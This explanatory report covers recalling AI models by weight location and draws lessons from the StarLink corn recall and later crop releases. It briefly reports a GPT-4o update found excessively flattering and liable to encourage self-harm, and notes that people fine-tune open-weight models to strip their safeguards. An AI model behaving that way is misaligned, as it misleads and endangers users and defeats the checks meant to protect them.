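# Detecting and recalling AI models after harmful or unapproved deployment

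## What does it mean to recall an AI model?

An AI model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question or a photograph, into an output, such as an answer or a caption. Recalling one means taking back, disabling or putting out of service the copies that users already have. Carmakers and food companies have recalled faulty products for decades, and the same approach is fairly easy to apply to a model that runs only on its developer's own servers, but hard to apply to a file that strangers have copied. How much a recall can achieve therefore depends mostly on where the model's weights are.

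### Weights, copies and derivatives

Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, for example, has roughly 120 billion of them, stored in files that can be copied like any others. Running the model, called inference, means using a computer to calculate an output from the weights and an input, such as a Polish translation of a letter that someone types in. This doesn't change the weights. It also requires no contact with the company that trained them, so anyone with a copy and a powerful enough computer can run the model.

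Most people use hosted models, whose weights stay on servers that the developer or its cloud partners control. When someone types a question into ChatGPT, it travels over the internet to such a server, and only the answer comes back. Businesses often connect their own software to a hosted model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. A shop's customer-service chatbot may work this way, and shoppers may not know whose model is answering them.

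An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, run and alter. A hospital could download R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and run it on a computer with no internet connection. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review commissioned by governments, places models on a scale from those that no outsider can use, through apps and APIs, to those published with their training data and code. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a hosted model, that is, train it further for a particular purpose, without giving them the weights. Open-weight models can still come with conditions, such as the restrictive licence on Meta's Llama models, which anyone can download.

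People who have a model's weights can make derivatives, which are new models produced by training the original further, merging it with others or compressing it. A law firm might train Llama further on contracts, and a hobbyist might store each weight with fewer digits so that the model fits on a laptop. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, describe how derivatives accumulate as one person uploads a derivative and another downloads it, changes it and uploads the result. Public repositories hold millions of models, and a substantial share descend from comparatively few originals. A safety test of an original is weak evidence about the safety of its descendants. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of one large Llama model for less than $200 of computing.

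Distillation passes on a model's abilities without copying its weights. A company might ask a hosted model a million questions, save the answers and train a smaller model on them. The smaller model would keep working even if the hosted one went offline.

### Harmful models and unapproved ones

A model may cause harm even when everyone who runs it has permission. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which users were allowed to access through ChatGPT. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluation found the new version excessively flattering and liable to encourage self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version, a step known as a rollback.

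Unapproved deployment, by contrast, means running a model without a permission that law, contract or the developer's own rules require. It includes running stolen weights, gaining unauthorised access to a hosted service, using a licensed model beyond the terms of its licence, and releasing a model before it has the necessary approval.

In April 2026, news emerged of unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities that Anthropic had limited to about 40 companies. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, a handful of people in a private chat group gained access on the day of the announcement. One worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's location from leaked information about Anthropic's past practices. Anthropic told reporters it had no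 evidence that the access extended beyond one vendor's systems, according to The Next Web. No one has reported that the weights were taken.

Harmful and unapproved deployments call for different evidence. To act against a harmful model, somebody has to show that harm occurred and that the model contributed to it, and people may dispute both for months. To establish that a deployment is unapproved, they only have to show that it lacks permission. The chat group's access to Mythos was unauthorised even though the group had reportedly not used it for cyberattacks. But unapproved deployments are hard to find, because a model running on a private server may harm nobody and so prompt no complaints. A deployment can also be both harmful and unapproved, for instance when a thief removes the safeguards from a stolen model and sells access to fraudsters.

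### The steps of a recall

Any recall, of a model or a motor car, has four steps:

1. Detect: somebody notices that something is wrong.
2. Identify and trace: investigators establish which model and version is involved, where it came from and who else is running it.
3. Stop supply: the developer, a distributor or an authority prevents anyone new from getting it.
4. Deal with the copies already out: somebody disables, replaces or deletes them.

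The later steps were easy with GPT-4o. OpenAI knew which model it was serving, and no user had a copy, so switching versions both stopped supply and dealt with existing users. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI could delete the files from its page, but it would still have to do all of the fourth step, dealing with existing users.

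Lawyers have separate words for the last two steps. A shop withdraws a faulty toaster when it clears it from the shelves, and the maker recalls it when it asks owners to bring theirs back. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, makes the same distinction. The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online edition of the Act's definitions, defines withdrawal as any measure to prevent an AI system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. It defines recall as any measure that aims at "return to the provider or taking out of service or disabling the use" of a system that deployers already have. The 2026 amendments kept both definitions, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* shows.

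The definition of recall is broad in that it covers any measure aimed at disabling a system, even if nothing is returned to the provider and some copies remain in use. It is narrower in other respects. Both definitions concern AI systems, such as a chatbot or a tool for sorting job applications, while the Act defines general-purpose AI models separately, so a bare file of weights fits the wording less easily than a finished product does. A "deployer" is a person or body using a system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. A hobbyist who runs a downloaded model at home is therefore not a deployer, and an effort to get that copy deleted would seem to fall outside the Act's meaning of recall, even though the practical work would be the same.

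A developer that cancels a model before release has not recalled it. In September 2026, OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after its researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The public had never had the model, so OpenAI had no outside users to trace and no outside copies to disable.

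### Four situations

What anyone can do about a deployed model depends on who has the weights.

| Where the weights are | Who can see the model in use | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Only on servers the developer or its cloud partners control | The developer, and to some extent its cloud partners | The developer, for everyone at once |
| With licensed customers, or installed on devices | The customer or device owner; the developer only if the software or the contract provides for reports | The customer or owner; the developer through the contract or a software update |
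| With a thief, or with whoever received a leak | The holder | The holder, or an authority or cloud company that finds the machines |
| On public download sites | Each user, for that user's own copy | Each user, for that user's own copy; a download site can only remove its files |

A developer has the most control over a model it hosts, because every request passes through servers it can reach. Toh and Jain list what a host can do: monitor use, limit the rate of requests, spot unusual activity, revoke accounts, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model, as Anthropic temporarily did with its Fable 5 model in 2026. Detecting misuse is harder than stopping it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, observe that companies offering a model through an API can see little of what their customers do with it. The chat group that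 got into Mythos reportedly still had access about two weeks later, when the story broke. Because Anthropic controlled the servers, it could shut such users out once it knew about them.

Changing or withdrawing a hosted service does not take back the answers it has already given, as *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026), a paper on whether outsiders can extract personal data from trained models, points out. An attacker can keep those answers and analyze them later with a stronger method, or combine them with data that has since become available. Code that the model wrote for a customer and answers saved for distillation also remain after a complete shutdown.

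Licensed and installed copies, such as a model that a bank runs in its own data centre or a small one that works offline on a phone, are a middle case. The developer usually knows who the bank is and can demand that it stop using the model, but cannot verify that the bank has deleted the files unless the contract allows inspection. An update can replace or disable the model on a phone if the phone goes online and accepts it. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* counts weights shared with a known partner, like published weights, as releases that cannot be withdrawn. That caution makes sense for privacy, where a single retained copy may be enough to do the damage, but it is too pessimistic for recalls in general. An identifiable customer under contract has good reasons to delete the files when the developer asks, and most of the benefit of a recall may come from such customers.

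When model weights are stolen, the developer has no contract with the thief and often does not know who the thief is. It may not know that a copy exists, and even if it does, it has no request log and no account to close. Police might seize the machines, or a cloud company might discover that it is renting computers to the thief and cut off access, but somebody has to find the copy first. This is largely reasoning from first principles, since Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. They expect the risks to resemble those of published weights, possibly without any of the mitigations, because the most capable models are attractive targets and a thief has no reputation or lawful business to protect. They also cite research indicating that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers.

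Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody has a list of everyone who holds a copy. Hugging Face can count downloads, but it cannot see what people do with the model afterwards. It can remove a model from its site, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual misuse, but a determined person can still find a copy that someone else has stored or uploaded elsewhere. The developer can publish a corrected version, but this helps only those who choose to install it. Modified versions make recall even harder, and Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

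This independence from the developer is also a large part of the appeal of open weights. The hospital with its offline copy of R1 keeps its patients' data on site, and no supplier can cut off its access to the model. Bengio and colleagues accept that such benefits may outweigh the added risk of publishing the weights of models too weak to be dangerous.

A model can be in several of these situations at once. If DeepSeek closed its own app, R1 would still run in other companies' data centres and on private machines. A model can also move between these situations, but in practice only towards less control, because, as Tse and colleagues put it, a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. This is a reason to release models slowly, as Z.AI, a Chinese developer that co-wrote their framework, did with GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled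 settings. Z.AI then widened access and offered an API, and it published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Until then, it could still have decided not to publish them.

Recalling an AI model is more like recalling a genetically modified crop than a car or a toaster. Seed and model weights can both multiply without their maker's help, and both can mix with approved products that look the same. American regulators and food companies faced these problems in 2000, when StarLink, a modified corn not approved for human food, turned up in groceries.

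## How was StarLink corn found, traced and taken out of the food supply?

StarLink corn made its own insecticide. The company Plant Genetic Systems had given it a gene from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* for Cry9C, a protein that kills a caterpillar called the European corn borer. By 2000, after a sale and a merger, the product belonged to Aventis CropScience. American farmers grew StarLink for only three seasons and never on more than 0.43% of the country's corn land, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *White Paper Concerning Dietary Exposure to Cry9C Protein Produced by StarLink Corn* (2008). Food companies still had to recall more than 300 products.

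### Approved for animals but not for people

Three American agencies review engineered crops. The Department of Agriculture (USDA) considers whether a plant could harm other plants, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees most food safety, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulates pesticides, including those that plants make. USDA and the FDA raised no objection to StarLink, but the EPA could not rule out that Cry9C might cause allergies in people. In May 1998 the EPA gave StarLink a "split approval", registering it for animal feed and industrial uses, such as fuel, but not for human food. *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2008), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, notes that StarLink was the first and only engineered pesticide to receive a split approval. The market for a feed-only crop was still large, since about 80% of American corn typically goes to animals,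 by EPA's figures.

No laboratory test can show in advance whether a new protein will cause food allergies, so assessors look for warning signs. *Starlink Corn* (Bucchini and Goldman, 2002) describes the two main ones, which are that the protein resembles a known allergen and that it survives digestion and cooking long enough to reach the immune system. Cry9C resembled no known allergen, but it lasted four hours in an acid solution of pepsin, a stomach enzyme, and ten minutes at 90°C. Its developers had also altered the protein in a way that made it harder for trypsin, another digestive enzyme, to break down. This evidence didn't prove that Cry9C was an allergen, but it meant that the EPA could not reach the "reasonable certainty of no harm" that the law requires for pesticides in food.

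The EPA relied on the company to keep StarLink out of human food. The company had to get growers to sign agreements to use the corn only as the registration allowed. It also had to ensure a 660-foot buffer around StarLink fields, because pollen could carry the gene to neighbouring corn. The company tracked its own sales, and Bucchini and Goldman found no clear way for the EPA to check this tracking.

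Regulators also had no test for the corn. The EPA normally requires a pesticide maker to supply a method for measuring residues, so that inspectors can enforce the legal limit. It had exempted Cry9C in animal feed from any limit, so it didn't ask for a method. As a result, the FDA did not monitor food for StarLink and could not have started quickly.

An early sign of trouble came in December 1999, when a survey commissioned by Aventis asked 230 StarLink farmers what had happened to their corn. Two had sold it for food or export, and another 12.6% did not know where it had gone after they sold it. The survey became widely known only through a New York Times report in September 2001, long after outsiders had found StarLink in food. *The StarLink Case*, by Taylor and Tick, includes that report in its chronology.

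### The taco shells

In July 2000, Genetically Engineered Food Alert, a coalition of environmental and food-safety groups, began a campaign to remove engineered ingredients from American grocery shelves. It commissioned an independent laboratory, Genetic ID, to test foods. On 18 September, the Washington Post reported that the laboratory had found traces of StarLink DNA in Kraft's Taco Bell taco shells from a Washington-area supermarket.

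Some government officials doubted the result, but the FDA had no method of its own for checking it and had to develop one with help from Aventis. On 22 September, four days after the news report, Kraft recalled all the Taco Bell shells it had sold through supermarkets, because further tests had confirmed the finding. Aventis (2000) lists more DNA tests on taco shells on 28 and 29 September. The FDA announced its own confirmation in early October.

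The shells were traced from the shop to the mill within days through company records. PepsiCo's Sabritas subsidiary had made them in Mexicali, Mexico, using corn from an Azteca Milling plant in Plainview, Texas. Azteca said that it bought only from farmers whose contracts limited them to varieties on its list, none of which were engineered.

### A test for DNA and a test for protein

Investigators used two main kinds of test. The first, called PCR, copies a chosen stretch of DNA until there is enough to detect. It was the most sensitive method available and worked on finished food, but FDA (2001), in guidance for millers, judged it impractical for checking corn shipments in the field. A positive PCR result shows that StarLink went into a food, but not that the food still contains Cry9C protein, the suspected allergen.

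The second test detects the protein itself. A worker grinds a sample of corn, mixes it with water and applies the liquid to a strip containing antibodies that react with Cry9C, which gives a yes or no result on the spot. The test could reliably detect one StarLink kernel among 800, or roughly 20 parts of Cry9C per billion. However, it could not show whether the protein came from StarLink, because some natural strains of *Bacillus thuringiensis* also make Cry9C. It was also of little use on foods that had lost their protein in processing. Wet milling, which produces corn syrup, oil and starch, removes nearly all of the protein. Dry milling, which produces meal and flour, does not, so the FDA aimed its advice at dry mills and makers of masa, the dough used for tortillas.

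GAO says the laboratory found traces of the Cry9C protein in the taco shells, whereas the EPA's white paper says it found DNA. The white paper is probably right, because the Washington Post also reported genetic material, and Just Food, a trade publication covering an Aventis filing from late 2000, stated that nobody had yet documented Cry9C protein in food. Bucchini and Goldman note that the recalls went ahead on the DNA evidence. The EPA regarded the inserted gene and the protein together as the pesticide, and it had cleared neither for human food.

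### How many kernels to test

Nobody can test every kernel in a rail car, so a miller has to take a sample and accept some risk of missing StarLink. Suppose that a share *p* of the kernels are StarLink and that they are scattered at random. The chance that any one kernel is ordinary corn is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all *n* kernels in a sample are ordinary is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. To be 99% sure of catching at least one StarLink kernel, the miller needs to bring that chance down to 1%:

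(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.01, which gives *n* = ln(0.01) / ln(1 − *p*)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The miller must test about 2,300 kernels if 0.2% of them are StarLink, and about 4,600 if 0.1% are. When the StarLink share *p* is small, the number of kernels to test is close to 4.6 divided by *p*, so halving the share doubles the number. The size of the load hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so a barge requires about the same number of test kernels as a truck.

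The FDA recommended testing 2,400 kernels from every truck, rail car or barge. Because the strips could detect one StarLink kernel in 800, the miller would divide the sample into three batches of 800 and test each separately. If any batch tested positive, the whole load should go to animal feed or industrial use. The FDA calculated that this plan would catch a load containing 0.19% StarLink 99% of the time, which agrees with the formula. The last two columns below come from the FDA's table.

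| Share of StarLink kernels | Kernels needed for 99% confidence | Chance of missing it with 2,400 kernels | Chance of missing it with 4,800 kernels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | about 920 | 0.001% | below 0.001% |
| 0.2% | about 2,300 | 0.8% | 0.007% |
| 0.1% | about 4,600 | 9% | 0.8% |
| 0.05% | about 9,200 | 30% | 9% |
| 0.01% | about 46,000 | 79% | 62% |

The law allowed no Cry9C in human food, and the FDA said it was not setting an acceptable level. In practice, though, the sampling plan had a similar effect to setting one, because a load with one StarLink kernel in 10,000 would pass nearly four times out of five. Testing 4,800 kernels would have doubled the work and still let most such loads through.

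The calculation also assumes that the sample is representative and that the strips give no false results. StarLink from a single farm might all be in one part of a rail car, where a scoop from the top would miss it, so the FDA referred millers to USDA's sampling rules. In the FDA's example, a miller draws corn from 24 places in the load, mixes it thoroughly and then takes the 2,400 kernels from the mixture.

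### How the corn spread

StarLink got into other corn in two main ways. Pollen from StarLink fields fertilised nearby plants (cross-pollination), so a neighbour who had never bought StarLink could harvest kernels containing Cry9C. StarLink grain was also mixed with other corn during harvest, transport and storage (commingling).

StarLink often first got mixed with other corn on the farm. John Wichtrich, an Aventis vice president, said that some growers had not known about the restriction or had forgotten it, and that farmers with a small patch of StarLink on a large farm sometimes "just harvested it all together". Missouri's attorney general sued the company, alleging that it had failed to tell farmers about the restrictions or to label the seed properly. Either way, the signed agreements that the EPA had counted on did not ensure that farmers knew and followed the rules.

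From the farm, the corn usually went to a grain elevator, which buys corn from many farms and stores it together. Aventis said that farmers had apparently sold StarLink from the 2000 crop to dozens of elevators, perhaps hundreds, which unknowingly passed it on to millers. Taylor and Tick explain that only the farmer knows for certain which variety was planted, and the farmer controls only the first sale. After that, the trade handled yellow corn as a single commodity and mixed it without regard to regulatory differences. A record might show which elevator had supplied a mill, but it could not undo the mixing of corn from different farms.

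EPA's white paper lists at least seven or eight points between field and consumer where corn mixes with other corn, and estimates that mixing at just one of them, such as an elevator, dilutes StarLink three to five times. This mixing lowered the amount of Cry9C in any one mouthful but put a little StarLink into many more loads. Farmers had planted StarLink on 0.43% of corn land in 2000, but about 9.5% of the grain tested at mills and elevators in spring and summer 2001 was positive.

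Cry9C had also got into the seed of other corn varieties. In November 2000 the Garst Seed Company, which sold StarLink, announced that it had found the protein in a different hybrid it had produced in 1998. By April 2001 at least 78 American seed companies had found some contamination in their seed. That July the FDA found StarLink DNA in tortilla chips made from white corn. Developers had put the gene only into yellow varieties, and several food companies had switched to white corn to avoid it. Bucchini and Goldman considered such findings strong evidence of cross-pollination, but could not tell whether farmers had ignored the 660-foot buffers or pollen had travelled further than the EPA expected.

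### Recalling the food and buying back the grain

Aventis told distributors on 26 September 2000 to stop selling StarLink seed for the 2001 season. On 12 October, at the EPA's urging, it gave up its registration, after which nobody could lawfully sell the seed for planting. In March 2001, USDA announced that it would spend $15 million to $20 million buying contaminated seed of other corn varieties from small seed companies so that it would not be planted. Keeping contaminated seed from being planted was at least as important as recalling food, because it would have produced another contaminated harvest.

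For corn that farmers already had, USDA and Aventis set up a buy-back in which USDA would buy StarLink, and corn from the buffer strips around it, at the local price on 2 October plus 25 cents a bushel, and Aventis would reimburse USDA. The premium gave farmers a reason to come forward. The split approval that had caused the problem also made the clean-up easier, because the corn could still lawfully be fed to animals or made into ethanol. However, some buyers, including the chicken producer Tyson Foods, refused StarLink even as feed.

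In mid-October 2000, Aventis estimated that 88% of the year's StarLink was in storage on farms or had gone to feed, while another 9 million bushels had left the farms. By 27 October, officials said they had tracked down all but 1.2 million bushels of the 80-million-bushel crop, or 1.5%. Some of the corn they had traced still had to be recovered, and the figure covered only the 2000 harvest. Farmers had also grown nearly 250,000 acres of StarLink in 1999, and in January 2001 the FDA warned that some of that corn might still be in elevators.

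Meanwhile, ConAgra recalled 12 cornmeal products, the supermarket chain Safeway recalled its own-brand taco shells, and the tortilla maker Mission Foods recalled everything it made from yellow corn. Kellogg shut a plant in Michigan because it could not guarantee that its corn was free of StarLink. Abroad, a Japanese consumer group found StarLink in snacks and animal feed, and South Korea recalled 32,000 pounds of tortillas.

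Testing continued for years at more than 400 mills, elevators and other sites, which used strips supplied by Aventis and its successor company to run over 4 million tests on more than 4 billion bushels. The share of positive results fell from about 9.5% in 2001 to 0.04% in 2004–05 and 0.01% in 2005–06. The industry was running about 70,000 tests a month in 2005–06, so 0.01% still meant around seven positives a month. GAO reports that USDA testing in 2006 and 2007 found no trace of the protein in its samples.

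Many of those late positives may have been mistakes. When a USDA laboratory repeated the strip test on 56 samples that had tested positive in the field, 42 came back negative. A more sensitive laboratory test found apparent traces of Cry9C in most of the 23 samples it was used on. But it also gave positive readings on some corn kernels from the 1970s and early 1980s, before StarLink existed, and a second USDA laboratory could not reproduce them. Once a contaminant becomes very rare, a large share of even a good test's positives are false, so investigators cannot easily tell the last traces from errors.

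In 2008 the EPA concluded that further screening at mills would make almost no difference to what people ate, and the FDA withdrew its testing guidance that April. The EPA's highest estimate of daily intake had fallen from 57 micrograms a person in 2000 to 0.007 in 2006. The real drop was probably smaller, because the 2000 figure was a deliberately cautious upper limit that the agency's own scientific advisers considered too high. Still, there is little doubt that StarLink had almost disappeared. The buy-back and the diversion of contaminated loads removed much of it. The rest dwindled because farmers had stopped planting it and the remaining corn, unlike a computer file, was used up.

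### What it cost

Nobody knows how much StarLink cost farmers, but GAO cites two estimates by economists. Schmitz, Schmitz and Moss estimated that corn producers lost $26 million to $288 million in revenue in the 2000–01 marketing year. Carter and Smith compared corn prices with those of sorghum, a grain buyers can use instead, and estimated that StarLink lowered corn prices by 6.8% for a year. American farmers received about $15.2 billion for corn in 2000, so a 6.8% drop would have cost them roughly $1 billion.

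Federal support payments made up for some of the fall in prices, which may explain part of the gap. Schmitz and colleagues estimated that StarLink added between $172 million and $776 million to the government's bill, but USDA noted that good weather and weaker demand could also have lowered prices. In 2001 USDA reported that corn sales to Japan had fallen by more than 20% and exports to South Korea by more than 70%, but unusually large crops in Argentina and Brazil could also have contributed to those declines.

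Aventis paid for the buy-back and much of the testing, and agreed with 17 states to compensate farmers and elevators. Wichtrich expected finding and buying back the corn that had already left farms to cost about $100 million. Some businesses that had sold no StarLink also lost money. Taco Bell's restaurants used a different supplier from the one that made the supermarket shells, but their franchise holders said customers had stayed away. The parent company agreed to pay them $60 million.

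### Did StarLink make anyone ill?

After the first news reports, people began telling the FDA that they had fallen ill after eating corn products. The FDA asked the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) to help investigate. CDC staff reviewed the reports, questioned people whose symptoms fitted an allergy, obtained medical records and collected blood samples. They identified 28 people with apparent allergic reactions. The FDA developed a blood test for antibodies to Cry9C, tried it on samples from 17 people and found no evidence that the protein had caused their reactions.

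This was reassuring but far from conclusive. The group of 17 was small, and some of the EPA's scientific advisers questioned how well the blood test worked. Developers would ideally check such a test on someone known to have the allergy, but when a protein is new to the human diet, there may be no such person. The advisers also asked why investigators had not looked for more patients through doctors across the country, and officials replied that they had lacked the money. Ten of 11 samples of leftover food from people who had complained contained no StarLink, which made it an unlikely cause in those cases but did not show whether Cry9C could cause an allergy in others.

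In July 2001 the advisers again saw a "medium" likelihood that Cry9C was a potential allergen, based on its chemistry, and a low probability that the small amounts in American food would cause allergies. They could not identify a level of exposure that was certain to be safe. Aventis had asked the EPA to allow up to 20 parts per billion in food, but the EPA said the evidence did not support setting a limit. EPA (2007) later stated that no scientific evidence linked StarLink to allergic reactions. That is accurate, but so few people had been tested that an uncommon allergy could have gone unnoticed.

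The recalls could begin before anyone knew whether StarLink made people ill, because it was unlawful in human food either way.

### Two new rules

StarLink led to two changes in how the EPA regulates engineered pesticides. First, the agency announced in March 2001 that it would end split approvals. It would approve a crop such as corn for animals only if it also approved the crop for people. Environmental groups, food manufacturers and supporters of biotechnology had all called for this within days of the taco shell recall.

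This reasoning makes sense because the grain trade had no way to keep two kinds of yellow corn apart. But Taylor and Tick pointed out that the pesticide and food laws did not explicitly allow the EPA to refuse a product that was safe for animals merely because it might end up in human food. They also warned that a blanket refusal could block useful products, such as a grain with an added nutrient that is good for livestock but undesirable for people. They asked how sure the EPA would need to be that a product would stay out of human food before making an exception.

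The second change was that the EPA began to require developers to supply a quick test for the modified gene as part of registration, even for products exempt from a residue limit. If this rule had applied in 1998, the FDA could have checked the taco shells almost at once. It could also have tested groceries before the activists did, if it had the staff and a reason to look. In 2001, Taylor and Tick noted, the FDA had no field resources for routine monitoring of engineered crops. Outside testers discovered three of the five later releases into the food and feed supply that GAO lists.

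## What did later crop incidents show about finding the source and undoing a release?

By autumn 2008, GAO had counted five more releases of unapproved engineered crops into the American food and feed supply, or into crops meant for it. None is known to have made a person or animal ill.

| Release | Cause | Who noticed it first | Remedy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProdiGene corn, 2002 | Corn from an earlier trial regrew among soybeans; pollen may have reached other corn | USDA inspectors | Destruction of 500,000 bushels of soybeans and 155 acres of corn | About $3.5 million, plus a $250,000 fine |
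| Bt10 corn, 2004 | Mislabelled seed | Probably a seed manufacturer working with Syngenta | Destruction of remaining seed; tests on exports | About $1.9 million in fines, plus the tests |
| Liberty Link rice 601, 2006 | Unknown | Riceland Foods or one of its customers | Approval after the fact; a halt to planting the affected variety | With rice 604, $741 million to $1.285 billion by an environmental group's estimate |
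| Liberty Link rice 604, 2006 | Unknown | Testers in Arkansas | Federal order against planting the affected variety | Included above |
| Event 32 corn, 2008 | Mixing, probably at one research field | Dow AgroSciences, its developer | Stop-sale order; recall of unplanted seed | No detectable effect on trade |

GAO is inconsistent about who discovered some of these incidents. Its summary table lists third-party testing for Bt10 and both kinds of rice, while its appendix describes the developers notifying the government. Both can be true if an outsider noticed the problem and the developer then confirmed and reported it, which is roughly what happened with Bt10 and rice 601. GAO also dates Event 32 to 2008 in the table and 2006 in the appendix. Farmers first planted the seed in 2006, but Dow reported it on 25 January 2008, according to the trade publication Farm Progress, so 2008 is the year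 of discovery.

### Corn for a pig vaccine

In 2001 the biotechnology company ProdiGene used a Nebraska field to test corn that made a protein for a pig vaccine. The next year, seed left from that crop sprouted among soybeans in the same field. USDA inspectors found these plants, which farmers call volunteers, on a routine visit, Choi reported in *Black eye for ag biotech*.

USDA told ProdiGene to remove the plants, but the soybeans were harvested first and taken to a grain elevator holding 500,000 bushels. USDA found out before any soybeans left the elevator and ordered all of them destroyed. The FDA said that such a small amount of the corn would have posed no health risk. In a separate incident that year, USDA had ProdiGene destroy 155 acres of ordinary corn that pollen from the company's corn might have reached.

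Clark and Maselko (2020), in *Transgene Biocontainment Strategies for Molecular Farming*, put the cost to ProdiGene at about $3.5 million, on top of the fine. The company also agreed to outside audits, but in 2004 inspectors found signs of another possible release. In a 2007 settlement, ProdiGene agreed to stop applying for field trials.

USDA could act in time because it had authorised the trial and so knew where the corn had grown and when to look for volunteer plants. In response, it planned to inspect each drug-crop trial up to seven times, five during the growing season and two after harvest.

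### Two kinds of corn with the same protein

In the early 1990s, a predecessor of the seed company Syngenta inserted the same insecticide gene into corn several times. Each insertion, called an event, put the gene at a different place in the corn's DNA. Syngenta registered one event, Bt11, with the EPA and decided not to sell another, Bt10. But some containers of Bt10 seed were mislabeled, so the company bred and sold Bt10 as Bt11.

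The strip tests that had worked for StarLink could not distinguish Bt10 from Bt11 because both make the same protein. Only a DNA test could separate them, a testing firm explained in FoodNavigator's *Testing device for unapproved GM seed* (2005). Such a test looks for the junction between the inserted gene and the corn's own DNA, a junction that differs with each insertion. Comparing two AI models by their answers alone can also be inconclusive, since different weights may produce much the same output.

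Syngenta said that it discovered the mistake itself after changing its quality control. But according to a Nature report reposted by GMWatch as *US launches probe into sales of unapproved transgenic corn*, one of Syngenta's seed manufacturers was trying to use the corn in breeding experiments and told the company that the corn was not Bt11. The second account would explain GAO's reference to third-party testing, and it is plausible because a plant breeder has more reason than a farmer to check which event the seed contains.

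Syngenta wrote to the EPA on 15 December 2004, before it had told the agency which event was involved. By 7 January it had found Bt10 in two breeding lines and was trying to quarantine all the seed descended from them. By the end of the month it had found Bt10 in three more lines. EPA's *Consent Agreement* with the company, announced in December 2006, counts 1,037 sales or shipments between February 2002 and June 2004. Syngenta estimated that farmers might have planted up to 37,000 acres from 2001 to 2004.

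The EPA counted 1,053 violations by Syngenta, including imports and exports without the right paperwork. The maximum penalty was $6.07 million, but the agency cut it by 75% because Syngenta had reported itself. In 2003, the agency fined a company $72,000 for not immediately reporting a test that suggested a release from a field trial in Hawaii, even though the test later proved wrong. Developers therefore had a financial reason to report before they were sure what had happened.

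The government was less open with the public, which did not hear about Bt10 until March 2005. Officials said there had been no need to announce it, according to *Experts concern and alarm at US secrecy over unapproved seed*, a news report reposted by GMWatch. Syngenta destroyed the affected seed under USDA supervision (EPA, 2006), but nobody could retrieve the harvests that people and livestock had already eaten.

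Event 32 was also a near-copy of an approved product, Dow's Event 22. It is the only one of the five releases that the developer seems to have noticed first. USDA, EPA and FDA (2008) jointly reported that Dow had told them of extremely low levels in its corn seed. Samples contained about three Event 32 seeds per thousand, and farmers had planted 72,000 acres with the affected seed over two years. If the samples were typical, that equals about 216 acres of pure Event 32. Dow gave USDA its test, but the agency warned that the test might not be sensitive enough to find such small amounts in commercial seed.

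### Rice from an unknown source

Aventis, the company behind StarLink, began field trials in 1998 of rice 601, which could survive Liberty, one of the company's weedkillers. Aventis obtained approval for two nearly identical events, 06 and 62, but not for 601, which it last tested in 2001. Bayer then bought the business but sold none of this rice, because growers did not want varieties that Japan and the European Union had not approved.

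*Genetically Engineered Rice* (Endres and Gardner, 2006) describes how 601 was discovered. In January 2006 Riceland Foods, the largest American rice cooperative, found traces of engineered DNA in long-grain rice from the 2005 harvest. An export customer had detected them first, according to *USDA to rubber stamp contamination of food with illegal genetically engineered rice*, a statement by the Center for Food Safety, a campaign group critical of engineered crops. Riceland suspected that stray corn or soybeans had got into the rice during shared transport, and a genetics laboratory could not identify such a small trace. In May Riceland collected more samples, and many tested positive for Bayer's gene. It alerted Bayer in June, and Bayer confirmed that the rice was 601. USDA learned of this on 31 July and told the public on 18 August, seven months after Riceland found the traces.

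A laboratory can identify a particular genetic modification only if it knows which DNA sequence to look for, and the developer of an abandoned trial crop may be the only one who knows. Bayer gave USDA two tests, which the agency had verified by 24 August, according to USDA (2006). One detected a DNA sequence found in Liberty Link rice generally, and the other detected a sequence specific to 601.

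States and trade groups then began testing other rice. In December 2006 the Arkansas State Plant Board reported a positive result in Clearfield 131, a variety sold by the chemical company BASF. The source was a different Bayer event, rice 604, which might have gone unnoticed without the search for 601.

USDA spent more than 8,500 staff hours on its inquiry and visited more than 45 sites in 11 states and Puerto Rico, according to *USDA concludes genetically engineered rice investigation*. Investigators sampled 57 varieties harvested between 2002 and 2006. They found 601 only in a variety called Cheniere and 604 only in Clearfield 131, according to ISAAA's *USDA Concludes GM Rice Investigation* (2007). Both varieties and both events had grown at a research station affiliated with Louisiana State University.

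How 601 got into Cheniere remains unknown. Pollen from another field was an unlikely route because rice mostly pollinates itself. The two plots were also at least 160 feet apart, more than USDA required, according to university records cited in *Gene-Altered Profit-Killer*. Endres and Gardner suggest that volunteer plants, birds, floodwater or a seed-processing mistake could have introduced it. The contamination probably affected Cheniere's foundation seed, the small stock from which growers produce much larger amounts over several years, so a few stray grains could have spread to thousands of fields.

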